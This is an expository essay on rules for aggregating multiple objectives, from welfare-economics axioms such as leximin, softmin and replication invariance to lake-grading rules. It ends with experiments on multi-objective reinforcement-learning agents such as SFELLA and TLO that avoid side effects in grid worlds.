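In the transmitter case, rescuing Jones lowers his penalty from exp(−β) to exp(−6β) and raises each viewer's penalty from exp(−10β) to exp(−9.9β). At sharpness β = 1, his penalty falls by 0.365 and each viewer's rises by 0.0000048, so the softmin rule favors not rescuing him if there are more than about 76,500 viewers. At β = 2, the threshold is about 297 million viewers. Every fixed β has such a threshold. A planner could raise β as the audience grew, but would give up replication invariance.

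Health agencies face the same problem when they give finite extra weight to badly-off patients. Luptakova and Voorhoeve consider an ailment that takes away a thousandth of a healthy year for each year a person has it. Under ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis, 1,000 lifelong cases starting at age twenty outweigh the death of one twenty-year-old who would otherwise live equally long. A Norwegian proposal gives the death three times as much weight, which raises the number of cases needed to 3,000.

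### A fixed number of gainers or a fixed share

Sakamoto argues that minimal aggregation is too weak, because it has to hold for only one population size and lets the required gains and the permitted loss vary between profiles. A planner might instead accept one person's small loss whenever some fixed number of people gain enough (quantitative aggregation), or whenever some fixed share of the population does (ratio aggregation).

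Quantitative aggregation conflicts with minimal non-aggregation and weak Pareto even without replication invariance or Pigou–Dalton transfer. Sakamoto's proof ends at a profile that is worse for everyone than the one it started from. In one version, 21 people start at 5 and 840 people start at 200. Suppose a gain of 3 for one of the worst-off justifies a loss of 1 for each of the best-off, and gains of 20 for ten people justify a loss of 1 for any one other person.

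1. Raise the 21 badly-off people from 5 to 8, one at a time. Each time, all 840 others lose 1, so they end at 179.
2. Take 1 point from one of the 21 and give 20 points each to ten of the 840. Do this four times for each of the 21, choosing a different ten every time.

The second stage has 84 steps, so each of the 840 gains exactly once and rises to 199, while the 21 each fall from 8 to 4. Everyone ends one point lower than they started, although every step was acceptable under the axioms.

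Ratio aggregation avoids this, because ten people are a smaller share of a larger population. Sakamoto shows that it is compatible with minimal non-aggregation, anonymity, strong Pareto and Pigou–Dalton transfer, using a rule that ranks profiles by

w × (sum of uᵢ − θ over everyone below θ) + (1 − w) × (average score),

where θ is a poverty line and the weight w can depend on the size of the population. Let w be 0.2 in a population of a million. A gain of 10 for one person below the line adds about 2, while a loss of 1 for everyone else subtracts 0.8, so the poor person wins. If that person loses 1 instead, the value falls by 0.2, but gains of 10 for a tenth of the population add 0.8. Gains of 10 for a hundred people add only 0.0008 and are not enough. With these gains and losses, the rule can do both jobs in a large population only if the required share is at least about 1%.

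This rule violates replication invariance because it adds up poverty but averages everything else. Suppose one of five people falls from 3 to 2, below the line, while the other four are above it and gain 2 each. The value changes by −0.2 + 0.8 × 7/5 = 0.92, so the change is an improvement. With ten copies of everyone and the same w, the value changes by −2 + 1.12 = −0.88, so the change is no longer an improvement.

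The rule can also permit a terrible loss. Sakamoto's example is a nation called Omelas, named after the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. With θ = 0 and w = 0.2, the rule lets one person fall from 0 to −100 if everyone else rises from 100 to 200. Capping the value of high scores could prevent this, but gains to people who are already well off would then count for almost nothing.

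### Another route to leximin

Sakamoto also derives leximin from a stronger non-aggregation condition that has no poverty line. For every gain α, there must be some smaller loss β such that one person's gain of α justifies a loss of β for any number of others, as long as they all remain better off than that person. Leximin is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with anonymity, strong Pareto and replication invariance. The proof uses neither Hammond equity nor Pigou–Dalton transfer.

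For example, take 3,000 copies of D, which is (4, 5, 9, 9, 9) sorted from lowest to highest, and suppose a gain of 0.5 justifies losses of 0.001. We raise the 3,000 people at 5 to 5.5, one at a time, and each time everyone who started at 9 loses 0.001. By the end, the people who started at 9 are at 6. By replication invariance, (4, 5.5, 6, 6, 6) is at least as good as D. B is (4, 6, 6, 6, 6), which is better still by strong Pareto, so B is better than D, as it is under leximin.

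### Dropping replication invariance

If the weights in a geometric Gini halve with each step up from the lowest score, the lowest score has more weight than all the others together. A gain to the worst-off person therefore outweighs equal or smaller losses to everyone else, however many there are, as long as the order stays the same. The rule also satisfies minimal aggregation.

Fleurbaey and colleagues show that giving each person twice the weight of the next better-off person can violate replication invariance, the requirement that duplicating the whole population leave the ranking unchanged. With weights of 2 and 1, (3, 10) beats (5, 5) by 16 to 15. With two copies of everyone, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and (5, 5, 5, 5) beats (3, 3, 10, 10) by 75 to 66. They suggest this reversal could be defended on the grounds that the same degree of inequality is more alarming in a larger population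 because more people are badly off, but they find replication invariance too compelling to give up.

Sakamoto makes the more practical objection that a geometric Gini gives almost no weight to nearly everybody in a large population, even if the weights fall slowly. Suppose each weight is 1/1.01 of the one before and multiplies the square root of the score. For a million people, the rule ranks 100 for everyone above a profile with one person at 90, 999 people at 100 and 999,000 people at 300. It also violates ratio aggregation, because no fixed share of gainers is enough to outweigh the loss in every population.

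### Comparing claims in pairs

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposes a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Each person affected has a claim, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it. The planner then chooses the option that satisfies the claims with the greatest total strength, among those that count. Mann (2026) defends a view of this kind, on which no number of mild headaches can outweigh a premature death because a headache is too minor to count against a life.

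The Dutch Institute for Healthcare similarly accepts treatments that cost up to €80,000 for each healthy year gained if the illness is very severe, and up to €20,000 if it is fairly mild. People who lose less than a tenth of a healthy year annually to an illness have no claim on money that could save lives.

Counting only relevant claims creates a difficulty because a claim can be relevant against one competitor but not another. Suppose a claim counts if it is at least a third as strong as its strongest competitor, and a planner can save one person with a claim of 100, ten people who each have a claim of 40, or a hundred people who each have a claim of 15. The claims of 40 count against the claim of 100, and the claims of 15 count against the claims of 40, but the claims of 15 don't count against the claim of 100.

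- The ten beat the one, because 40 is relevant to 100 and their claims total 400.
- The hundred beat the ten, because 15 is relevant to 40 and the totals are 1,500 and 400.
- The one beats the hundred, because 15 is irrelevant to 100.

These comparisons form a cycle, so they don't give a ranking. If all three groups are available, the strongest claim is 100, so the hundred people's claims don't count and the planner saves the ten. If the one person then recovers without help, the planner should switch to the hundred, although the planner was never going to save that person. Patrick Tomlin has criticised limited aggregation for inconsistencies of this general kind, and Mann's *The relevance view* defends it against him.

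Fleurbaey and colleagues disagree among themselves about switches like this. Two of them think an option that is permissible on a long list must stay permissible when other options are removed, and the third doesn't. Together they show that the problem remains even if the planner gives up ranking the options and asks only which are permissible, provided the verdict on each pair still holds when other options are available. If every profile in the hundred-step chain is available, non-aggregation rules out each one except the last because of its successor. Aggregation, with replication invariance, rules out the last because of the first, so the planner has no permissible option.

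Cycles are a serious problem for an agent that acts without supervision. An agent that accepts each pairwise improvement can go round the cycle indefinitely, and one that compares all the options at once can change its plan because an option it had already rejected is no longer available.

### Keeping replication invariance and transitivity

A planner who keeps both has to accept one of the extremes, at least at some levels of welfare. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a compromise that first minimises the total shortfall below a poverty line, giving more weight to deeper poverty, and then breaks ties with a concave sum. It adds up gains and losses among the poor, but no number of gains above the line can outweigh a loss below it. If the line is at 4, raising one person from 3.90 to 3.91 justifies bringing everyone else down from 100 to 4. Lowering the line gives fewer people this priority,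 but a tiny gain to one of them still justifies any losses that leave everyone else at or above the line.

The alternative is to let small gains outweigh a large loss, but only when there are very many of them, as softmin does. In the transmitter case, the planner would leave Jones in pain if the audience were big enough. A planner who never expects 297 million viewers may find that easier to accept than a rule that ranks options in a cycle or one that impoverishes a whole population for a hundredth of a point.

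### When the objectives are goals

Subramanian notes in *Inequality, Poverty, Two Invariance Conditions, and a Product Rule* that replication invariance is widely considered harmless, although some have challenged it. When poverty is measured this way, only proportions matter, so having ten poor people in a hundred is no worse than having one in ten. Someone who thinks the number of poor people matters in itself has a reason to reject it.

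This reason does not apply to goals. People are separate however a planner lists them, but the number of goals depends on how the designer writes the list. If an agent pursues safety and speed, the designer could divide each into two parts that always score the same. This doubles the list without changing anything the agent cares about, yet under the geometric Gini with halving weights, the agent would switch from (3, 10) to (5, 5). Dropping replication invariance is therefore a worse solution for goals than for people.

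Replication invariance isn't enough for goals, because a designer may split only one of them. If we divide the fifth objective in the four-option table into two identical parts, A's sum rises to 42 and D's to 45, so D replaces A as the winner. The winner also changes from A to D under softmin at β = 0.1. Leximin rankings can reverse too. Leximin ranks (8, 2) above (2, 7), but if we split the second goal into two identical parts, it ranks (2, 7, 7) above (8, 2, 2). Maximin rankings don't change, because copying a score never changes the minimum.

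For the sum and softmin, the designer can keep a long list of small gains from counting for much just because it is long, by giving each goal a weight and dividing that weight among its parts. Softmin multiplies each penalty by its weight before adding them. If convenience has the same weight as safety, dividing it into 76,500 small conveniences gives each 1/76,500 of that weight, so together they count for no more than before.

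This doesn't help Jones, because each viewer is a separate person whose weight should equal his, so a larger audience has a larger total weight. Whether an agent's objectives should be weighted like separate viewers or like parts of one goal depends on what they stand for, which the designer has to decide before choosing the weights.

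## Units, zero points and errors in the lowest score

After listing and weighting the objectives, a designer still has to choose a unit and a zero point for each one. A cost score could be zero at no spending or at last year's budget, and could rise by one point for each euro saved or for each thousand. Some of these choices reverse a rule's ranking, while others don't affect it.

### What each rule needs to know

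The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of comparison. A level comparison shows whether a score on one objective is higher than a score on another. A unit comparison shows how many times larger a gain on one objective is than a gain on another. A zero comparison shows whether a score is above or below a meaningful zero, such as a poverty line.

The sum needs comparable units, but each objective can have its own zero point. Maximin and leximin need comparable levels but not comparable units. Power means other than the ordinary mean depend on ratios of scores, so they need a common zero. Softmin depends on differences between scores, so it needs comparable levels and a common unit.

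d'Aspremont and Gevers list the changes of scale that a rule might have to survive. For five of them, this table shows whether the ranking always stays the same:

| Change | Sum | Maximin, leximin | Product | Other power means (p < 1) | Softmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same number to every score | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Add a different number for each objective | Yes | No | No | No | No |
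| Multiply every score by the same positive number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Multiply by a different positive number for each objective | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Apply the same increasing function to every score | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Under softmin, a planner can make up for a common change of unit by adjusting the sharpness.

Two options, E with scores (2, 10) and F with scores (5, 5), are enough to show a reversal for each rule:

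| Rule | Winner | Change | New E and F | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | E, 12 to 10 | Double the first objective | (4, 10), (10, 5) | F, 15 to 14 |
| Maximin, leximin | F, 5 to 2 | Add 10 to the first objective | (12, 10), (15, 5) | E, 10 to 5 |
| Product | F, 25 to 20 | Add 10 to every score | (12, 20), (15, 15) | E, 240 to 225 |
| Softmin, β = 1 | F, 4.31 to 2.00 | Divide every score by 10 | (0.2, 1), (0.5, 0.5) | E, −0.17 to −0.19 |

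Some scales have a natural zero. d'Aspremont and Gevers give the example of a manager who compares two salespeople by the ratio of their sales. The same manager could not sensibly compare two divisions by the ratio of their profits if one of them had made a loss.

If the scores have no natural zero, a planner can choose a fallback option, such as leaving things as they are, and rank the other options by the product of their gains over it. This is the bargaining solution that John Nash proposed in 1950. Adding 10 to every score also raises the fallback's scores by 10, so the gains don't change. Doubling one objective's scores doubles every product, so the ranking doesn't change. The rule therefore needs neither a common unit nor a common zero, but it doesn't rank options that are worse than the fallback on some objective.

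A planner who knows only a pass mark for each objective can use a head-count rule, which compares options by their number of failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia's version, which counts people instead of objectives, prefers the option with fewer people below zero and breaks ties by following one fixed person's ranking. The rule ignores how far below the mark each score falls.

### Rescaling each objective from 0 to 1

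Planners often have no idea how a point on one objective compares with a point on another. The usual remedy is to give the worst available score on each objective a 0 and the best a 1, and to place the rest in proportion:

(score − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Adding the rescaled scores gives relative utilitarianism, which Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived from axioms in 1999. Applying leximin to the rescaled scores gives relative egalitarianism, which Sprumont derived from different axioms in *On relative egalitarianism* (2012).

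In the four-option table, relative utilitarianism gives A 4 points, D 2.83, B 1.71 and C 0.38, the same order as the plain sum. Relative egalitarianism ranks them B, A, D, C, so A moves from last place under plain leximin to second. A's 1 on the fifth objective and D's 4 on the first both become 0, because each is the lowest score any option gets on that objective.

Both rules assume that going from worst to best matters equally on every objective. If the plans differ by one euro in cost and by a hundred deaths, the euro counts as much as the hundred deaths. When the scores belong to different people, the assumption favours expensive tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions one person who is happy with cheap food and another who finds only caviar satisfactory. Each scores 1 with their favourite meal, but it isn't obviously fair to treat those scores as equal.

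Kenneth Arrow objected that adding an option which everyone considers the worst can change which option comes first. If E and F are the only options, each is best on one objective and worst on the other, so their rescaled profiles are (0, 1) and (1, 0) and both rules rank them equally. Now add an option G that is worse than both of them on both objectives:

- If G scores (0, 0), E becomes (0.4, 1) and F becomes (1, 0.5), so both rules prefer F.
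- If G scores (−10, 0), E becomes (0.8, 1) and F stays at (1, 0.5), so both rules prefer E.

Anyone who can add an option with no chance of being chosen can therefore decide the result. The same is true of the rescaling by spread that Hall and colleagues criticised.

The ranking can also change when the list stays the same. In an example from *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), one person's rescaled scores for three options are 1, 0 and 0, and another's are 1/3, 1 and 0. The first option beats the second by 4/3 to 1. If the first person's score for the second option rises to 1/2, the second option wins by 3/2 to 4/3, although neither person has changed which of the two they prefer. This seems less troubling than the trick with G, because the new score means that the first person would lose less by getting the second option.

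Sprumont thinks a fair rule should sometimes respond to new options. Suppose two people disagree about options a and b, so the rule ranks them equally. Then c becomes available, and one person ranks the three a, b, c while the other ranks them c, b, a. Now b is a compromise, and Sprumont argues the group should prefer it to a. Relative egalitarianism prefers b even if both people rate it barely above their worst option, with rescaled scores of (0.01, 0.01) for b and (1, 0) for a.

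Under either rule, adding an option doesn't change the ranking of the existing ones if its score on every objective falls within their range. Kurata and Nakamura explain that this condition, together with Pareto and continuity, leads to the 0–1 scale whichever rule the planner then applies. Sprumont defends the condition mainly as a convenience and sees no compelling ethical reason for it.

### Fixing the ends of the scale

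One precaution is to restrict which options can set the ends of the scale. Dhillon and Mertens include only options that are feasible and just, which keeps out outrageous proposals. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) takes each person's range over the Pareto front alone, so dominated options like G have no effect. But an option can be on the front because it is slightly better on one objective, even if it is terrible on another. Adding the option (6, −10) to E and F puts F ahead, and adding (−10, 11) puts E ahead.

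Peitler and Schlag describe two kinds of dependence on context. In one version of their rule, removing an option from the list can change how the others rank. In the other, people's preferences about options outside the list can affect the ranking. The second is harder to manipulate by changing the list, but the planner needs to know more about what people want.

In 2021, Fleurbaey and Zuber proposed choosing each person's scale so that a little extra income is worth the same to everyone at the poverty line. This ties the units to a fixed point instead of to the available options. It doesn't determine whose level is lower, so it helps a planner who adds scores more than one who uses maximin.

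A planner can also fix both ends of the scale in advance, for example at the worst and best outcomes anyone can imagine. d'Aspremont and Gevers note that Arrow's objection is then much weaker, because no new option can extend the range. Ecologists use a similar fixed reference when they grade European lakes. Moe, Lyche Solheim and colleagues (2015) explain in *Integrated assessment of ecological status and misclassification of lakes* that ecologists divide each reading by the value expected in a lake undisturbed by people. Adding a filthy lake to the survey therefore doesn't change any other lake's score.

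### How noise lowers the minimum

Even on a good scale, readings contain errors. If an instrument reads 10 points too high for every option, the ranking by sum stays the same, but the maximin ranking can reverse, as in the table for E and F. Independent errors in the readings largely cancel out in a sum, whereas maximin picks out the most unfavourable error.

Suppose all the objectives have the same true score, and each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of one point. The mean of the readings is unbiased, and its standard deviation is 0.32 points with ten objectives and 0.1 with 100. But the lowest reading is too low by an average of 1.54 points with ten objectives and 2.51 with 100.

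Errors in the scores lower the minimum most for options with even scores, which can change the option maximin picks. Suppose one option truly scores 5 on all ten objectives, and another truly scores 4 on one and 10 on the rest. Maximin should pick the first. But the first option's lowest measured score averages 3.46, because any of its ten scores can come out lowest, while the second's averages about 4. As a result, maximin wrongly picks the second option about two times in three.

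Softmin lies between the sum and maximin. Normal errors with standard deviation σ multiply each penalty by exp(β²σ²/2) on average. In the Kolm–Pollak form, which averages the penalties, these errors lower the value of equal scores by at most βσ²/2 on average. With β = 1 and σ = 1, the average loss is about 0.4 points with ten objectives and about 0.5 with 100, and adding more objectives cannot raise it above 0.5.

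The same factor gives poorly measured objectives extra influence. At β = 1, the average penalty for an objective whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 is about 4.5 times that for an equally good objective whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. A planner who knows the size of the errors can divide each penalty by its factor, which removes this bias but not the random variation.

### When a low reading is a warning

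Under the European Union's Water Framework Directive of 2000, governments had to grade each lake as high, good, moderate, poor or bad, and restore those below good. Official guidance recommended "one-out, all-out", which applies maximin to the grades by giving each lake the grade of its worst biological element.

Moe and colleagues applied it to ten Polish lakes with readings for five elements: floating algae, attached algae, larger plants, invertebrates and fish. Averaging the grades gave a better result than one-out, all-out for nine of the lakes. They then simulated 10,000 new readings for each element at three levels of error. As the error grew, one-out, all-out put lakes in the wrong class more often, while the rate of misclassification under averaging did not change significantly. One-out, all-out produced significantly more grades that were too low, and averaging produced more that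 were too high.

The overall rate of wrong grades did not differ significantly between the rules. Here too, a grade counted as wrong if it differed from the one the same rule gave to the original readings, so the simulation tests how stable each rule is, not whether its grades are right.

A defender of one-out, all-out can reply that a monitoring programme should look for low readings. The directive appeals to the precautionary principle, and on this view one damaged element is a sign that something is wrong with the whole lake. If grading a damaged lake too high, and so leaving the damage in place, is much worse than wasting restoration money on a healthy lake graded too low, a rule that errs towards low grades may be the better choice.

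This defence is stronger when the elements detect different problems. According to *Combination of multiple biological quality elements into waterbody assessment of surface waters* (2013), one-out, all-out gave acceptable results when each element responded to a different pressure and the measurements were not too uncertain. Adding elements affected the grades, which was especially a problem when all the elements responded to the same pressure. Such elements should agree, so a single low reading is more likely to be an error. If only the fish respond to a pollutant, a low score for fish may be the only sign of it.

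The guidance also allowed graders to leave out an element with very uncertain readings. When Moe and colleagues left out the invertebrates, the grades of two lakes improved. They warn that the missing element may be the most vulnerable one, and that people may eventually stop monitoring it. Giving an uncertain element a smaller weight keeps it in the assessment, but someone could choose the weights to get the grade they want.

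It is often better to measure the lowest element again. The first reading is probably too low because the planner singled it out for being the lowest. A second reading doesn't have this bias, so the planner can use it instead of the first and still take the low score seriously as a warning.

### Objectives that no option improves

Some objectives have the same very low score whatever the planner does. Maximin then ranks all the options equally, while leximin compares their next-lowest scores.

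Softmin still puts weight on the stuck objective, and that weight can be very large. If we add a sixth objective with a score of 0 to the four-option table, that objective takes about 97.5% of the weight in option D at β = 1. The ranking stays the same, but D's lead over B shrinks from about 0.105 to 0.003, and a small gain on any of D's other objectives adds only about a fortieth as much to D's softmin score as before. A program that learns in small steps may need larger ones to compensate.

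The ranking is reliable only if the stuck score is exactly the same for every option. If B's reading on the sixth objective is just 0.003 higher than D's, softmin at β = 1 prefers B. Under maximin and leximin, any difference in the lowest readings decides the choice, so measurement error alone can determine it.

Rescaling each objective to run from 0 to 1 makes this worse. If the true score is 0 for every option but the readings run from −0.01 to 0.01, one option gets a 1 and another a 0 because of error alone. If all the readings were equal, the formula would divide zero by zero. Sprumont avoids this by giving every option a 1 on that objective.

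Rounding the readings restores the ties that leximin needs before it can compare the next-lowest scores, but a small error can put a reading near a boundary in the wrong class. In one of the Polish lakes, the floating algae scored 0.39, just below the boundary of 0.4 between poor and moderate, and more than 40% of the simulated readings fell in a different class. If the planner knows that no option can affect an objective, removing that objective is simpler than rounding and also lets maximin compare the options again.

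### Averaging the lowest few scores

A planner who worries about a single bad measurement can rank options by the average of their lowest few scores. This is a rank-weighted sum with equal weights on the lowest positions and zero on the rest, which d'Aspremont and Gevers include in the generalised Gini family. It satisfies weak Pareto but not strong Pareto, because gains among the higher scores may leave the average unchanged.

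If the planner averages the three lowest scores, an error that makes one reading 9 points too low reduces the result by at most 3 points, but could reduce the minimum by 9. Averaging also reduces the bias from ordinary noise. If ten scores are truly equal and have errors of one point, the average of the three lowest readings is about 1.07 points too low, compared with 1.54 for the lowest alone.

For longer lists, the planner can average a fixed share of the scores, such as the lowest tenth. This average is about 1.7 points too low with 100 objectives, and its error approaches 1.75 points as the list grows, while the error in the minimum keeps increasing. Averaging a fixed share also satisfies replication invariance, provided the share is always a whole number of scores.

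This protection is a drawback when the low score is real. In the four-option table, the two lowest scores average 5.5 for A, 5 for B, 4.5 for D and 4 for C, so A wins despite its 1. The formula picks A whether or not that 1 is accurate. This prevents a mistake if the 1 is a misreading, but otherwise it hides a low score that maximin would have caught.

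## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent can estimate its future reward on each objective separately, as the Q-learning agents that Shah and Jeewa tested did. After every step, it adds the reward it just got to its estimate for the next action, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards that total. The estimates for each action form a profile, and the agent takes the action whose profile ranks highest under its aggregation rule. Suppose a delivery agent expects 30 points for the job and −1 for mess if it hurries, and 25 and 0 if it takes care. The sums are 29 and 25, so an agent that adds the scores will hurry. Maximin compares the lowest scores, −1 and 0, so an agent that uses it will take care.

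The rule also affects which actions the agent tries, and the agent learns only about those actions. A rule can rank the final profiles sensibly and still produce an agent that learns slowly or gets stuck.

### Soft maximin for human values

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, looked for a rule suited to agents that pursue human values, which conflict both between people and within one person. They wanted the agent to avoid large losses on any objective, but still to respond to gains and keep the objectives in balance. The rule should cope with many objectives, and a score of zero should keep its meaning of being no better or worse than doing nothing. They compared several rules, of which four matter most:

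- SFELLA, their main proposal, adds up f(x) over the objectives, where f(x) = ln(x + 1) for scores above zero and f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) for the rest. The name stands for "split-function exp-log loss aversion".
- MORE, which Matthias Rolf had proposed earlier, adds up −exp(−x). This is softmin with a sharpness of 1.
- TLO, or thresholded lexicographic ordering, comes from Peter Vamplew and colleagues. The agent first tries to bring a safety score up to a threshold, and considers the main task only among actions that do equally well on that.
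- The plain sum adds the scores as they are.

SFELLA and MORE treat losses below zero alike, but they differ in how much a gain can make up for. Under MORE, if two objectives start at 0, no gain in one can make up for a fall of more than 0.69 in the other. SFELLA has no such limit because the logarithm keeps growing, but the gain needed rises very steeply, and a fall of 3 points needs a gain of about 190 million.

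"Soft maximin" is a loose description of SFELLA. When all the scores are positive, SFELLA ranks options by the product of (score + 1), which puts D first in the four-option table, with 30,000 to A's 29,282. Using smaller units makes all the numbers larger, which moves softmin towards maximin but moves SFELLA towards the ordinary product when the scores are positive. In SFELLA, only negative scores get the steep penalties that make softmin resemble maximin.

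### Bottles, boxes and doors

Smith and colleagues first tested the rules in four small grid worlds that Vamplew and colleagues had designed. In each world, a primary reward gives the agent points for finishing the task and subtracts one point per step, while a separate impact reward penalises disturbances such as a bottle on the floor. The researchers then scored the agent on a measure they had not given it, the primary reward minus a penalty for damage remaining at the end.

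In Breakable Bottles, the agent delivers two bottles. It can carry both at once, but then it may drop one, and each broken bottle carries a 50-point penalty. Unbreakable Bottles is the same except that the agent can pick a dropped bottle up again. In Sokoban, a box blocks the way, and the shortest route pushes it permanently into a corner. In Doors, the quickest route leaves doors open behind the agent, with a 10-point penalty for each.

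Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes and then ran for another 100, and the researchers repeated everything 100 times. Each table cell gives the average score during learning, then afterwards. The last column is the plain sum with the primary reward divided by 100, which in effect gives impact 100 times its usual weight.

| Task | SFELLA | TLO | Sum | Sum, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 6.54 / 36.00 | 1.81 / 36.00 | 1.48 / 27.42 | 6.01 / 36.00 |
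| Unbreakable Bottles | 27.99 / 43.64 | 27.09 / 43.63 | 28.76 / 43.70 | 27.31 / 43.61 |
| Doors | 4.38 / 43.00 | 3.87 / 43.00 | −0.47 / 25.00 | 4.05 / 43.00 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 / 4.36 | 10.76 / 40.00 | −14.97 / −4.00 | 10.82 / 40.00 |

SFELLA did better than TLO during learning in three of the four tasks, but the two performed almost equally in those tasks afterwards. The gap was clearest in Breakable Bottles, where TLO agents sometimes picked up both bottles while exploring. Any move that could finish the task then risked dropping a bottle, and because TLO puts the safety threshold first, the agents stopped making progress. The problem went away as they explored less. SFELLA always gives the primary reward some weight, so its agents kept learning.

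In Sokoban, SFELLA did far worse than TLO, and practice didn't help. Its average score of 4.36 is what we would get if 19 of the 100 agents took the safe route, which scores 40, and 81 pushed the box into the corner, which scores −4. Smith and colleagues suggest that this task may require an agent to get safety right before it pursues anything else. Their function ELA, which adds a constant to MORE and so keeps its ranking, did better in Sokoban, averaging 5.28 during learning, but it fell well behind SFELLA in the other three tasks.

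The reweighted sum's results weaken the case for SFELLA more than any others. After learning, it scores within a few hundredths of a point of TLO in every task. During learning it scores higher than TLO, by a little in some tasks and a lot in others. It also comes close to SFELLA in the three tasks where SFELLA did well. These tasks therefore don't show that an agent needs a curved rule, since a sum with better weights was enough.

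In SFELLA's defence, the factor of 100 had to be found first. TLO also had help, because its threshold was already tuned to these tasks and its designers had specified which reward was the safety reward. SFELLA had neither advantage and still found the best behaviour in three of the four tasks.

### Changing the units and rounding the scores

Smith and colleagues expected SFELLA to have its biggest advantage when the units changed, because TLO's threshold would then be wrong. They multiplied one reward at a time by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100 and retrained every agent.

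SFELLA did significantly better than TLO during learning in ten of the 16 cases with a rescaled primary reward and significantly worse in five. With a rescaled impact reward, it did significantly better in six and worse in two according to the markings in the paper's table, although the text gives five wins. Multiplying the impact reward by 100 in Breakable Bottles cut SFELLA's learning score from 6.54 to −3.49, while the plain sum's score rose to 6.05. The exponential is a likely cause, since it turns a penalty of 1 into 1.7 but a penalty of 100 into a number with 44 digits.

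SFELLA needs suitable units, just as the sum needs suitable weights. Smith and colleagues designed it for scores that mostly lie between −3 and 3, but finishing one of these tasks earns up to 50 points. When they divided the primary reward by 100, SFELLA also reached 40 in Sokoban, and its final scores elsewhere barely changed. They propose calibrating the scale of each objective in future work.

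A further experiment tested whether SFELLA learned faster than TLO in Breakable Bottles because it responds to every small change. If so, rounding the impact estimates before applying the function should slow it down. With estimates rounded to the nearest 0.01, SFELLA averaged 6.61 during learning. Rounding to the nearest whole number reduced this to 4.08, and rounding to the nearest 100 reduced it to 1.39, below TLO's 1.82.

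This supports the explanation, though less strongly than it first appears. Rounding impact to the nearest 100 removes nearly all the information about safety, and the agent's score falls to about that of the plain sum. Rounding the primary reward to the nearest 100 gave a very poor score of −40.38, but that rounding turns 46 points into 0, which leaves the agent no reason to finish the task. Only the moderate rounding tests the idea fairly, and its effects varied. In Doors, rounding impact to whole numbers raised the score from 4.02 to 4.64.

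### Food, drink and gold

The other tasks have no end. In a world that Rolf devised, the agent moves between a food tile and a drink tile with a gap between them. Each step on the food tile adds 0.1 food and takes away 0.09 drink. Each step on the drink tile adds 0.02 drink and takes away 0.018 food, and each step in the gap takes away 0.001 of both. In this world, the agent also observes a running total of its past rewards, with older rewards counting for less.

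The agent that added its rewards settled on a single resource. A step on the food tile is worth 0.01 in total and a step on the drink tile 0.002, even when the other resource has run out. MORE and SFELLA agents moved back and forth between the tiles. Over the last 5,000 of 20,000 steps, both spent about 56% of their time on the drink tile and 11% on the food tile, and most of the differences between the two types of agent were small.

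Smith and colleagues then added a gold tile, which costs as much food and drink as the food and drink tiles do at their worst. Unlike the other resources, gold never runs down. When a visit paid 0.1 gold, both agents almost ignored it. At 1.6 gold per visit, the SFELLA agent spent 258 of its last 5,000 steps there and the MORE agent 40. That gives about 413 gold for SFELLA and 64 for MORE. (The paper gives 413.4 as the difference between them, but it matches SFELLA's total.)

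MORE agents visited the gold tile less often once the reward per visit exceeded about 0.2 to 0.4. Under MORE, a few rich visits make further gold practically worthless, while the loss in food and drink stays the same. At a score of 3, another point of gold adds about 0.05 under MORE and 0.25 under SFELLA. At a score of 10, it adds about 0.00005 under MORE and 0.09 under SFELLA.

Smith and colleagues consider this a success because SFELLA agents gave up a little food and drink for a lot of gold. But at the highest gold value, the agent's food and drink rewards averaged about −2 per 1,000 steps, so both stocks were shrinking. Old rewards fade from the running total, so it never falls far. If food were a real store that had to last, MORE's weaker response to gold might be the better policy. The experiment shows that SFELLA responds more to gains, as the formula implies, but not how much an agent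 should respond.

### Rank-weighted goals

Later experiments use other rules from the same family, and differ in whether the agent averages its returns (the total reward on each objective over a run) before or after combining them. Kim and colleagues, who built the portfolios of policies for different power means, recommend combining first when the result of a single run matters, and averaging first when an agent will run many times and its rewards accumulate. Smith and colleagues' agents average first, since they apply their functions to expected rewards, but they do so again at every step.

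In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) apply a rank-weighted sum to average returns. They point out that an agent using such a rule needs to remember what it has already collected. Suppose the lower score has a weight of 0.8 and the higher one 0.2, and the agent has collected (10, 0) so far. It can now add (0, 10) or (5, 5). If it considers only future rewards, it chooses (5, 5), which has a weighted sum of 5, over (0, 10), which has a weighted sum of 2. But (0, 10) is the better choice, because it would bring the total to (10, 10), with a weighted sum of 10, while (5, 5) would bring it to (15, 5), with a weighted sum of 7.

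They started from Envelope, an existing method that trains one network for all weightings of a sum. They replaced the sum with the rank-weighted rule, then added a memory of past rewards, and then let the agent choose at random among actions. The tasks were protecting two species that interact, gathering three resources, and choosing advertisements for seven products. The table gives the hypervolume of the solutions for each task, in units that differ between tasks.

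| Agent | Two species | Three resources | Seven products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope (weighted sums) | 2.35 | 17.51 | 10.55 |
| Rank-weighted | 2.22 | 16.92 | 10.45 |
| Rank-weighted, with memory | 2.34 | 20.38 | 10.51 |
| Rank-weighted, with memory and random choice | 2.91 | 24.40 | 10.62 |

Changing the rule alone did not improve hypervolume, and the gains with two and three objectives came from memory and random choice. With seven products, the differences are tiny compared with standard deviations of about 2. But hypervolume doesn't measure how evenly an agent treats the objectives. All three new agents beat Envelope and two other existing methods on the rank-weighted score in every task. This is encouraging, but only the new agents were trained on that score.

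As a side effect, a memory of the current run pushes the agent to balance its objectives within each run, although a goal defined on average returns could be met equally well by favouring different objectives in different runs.

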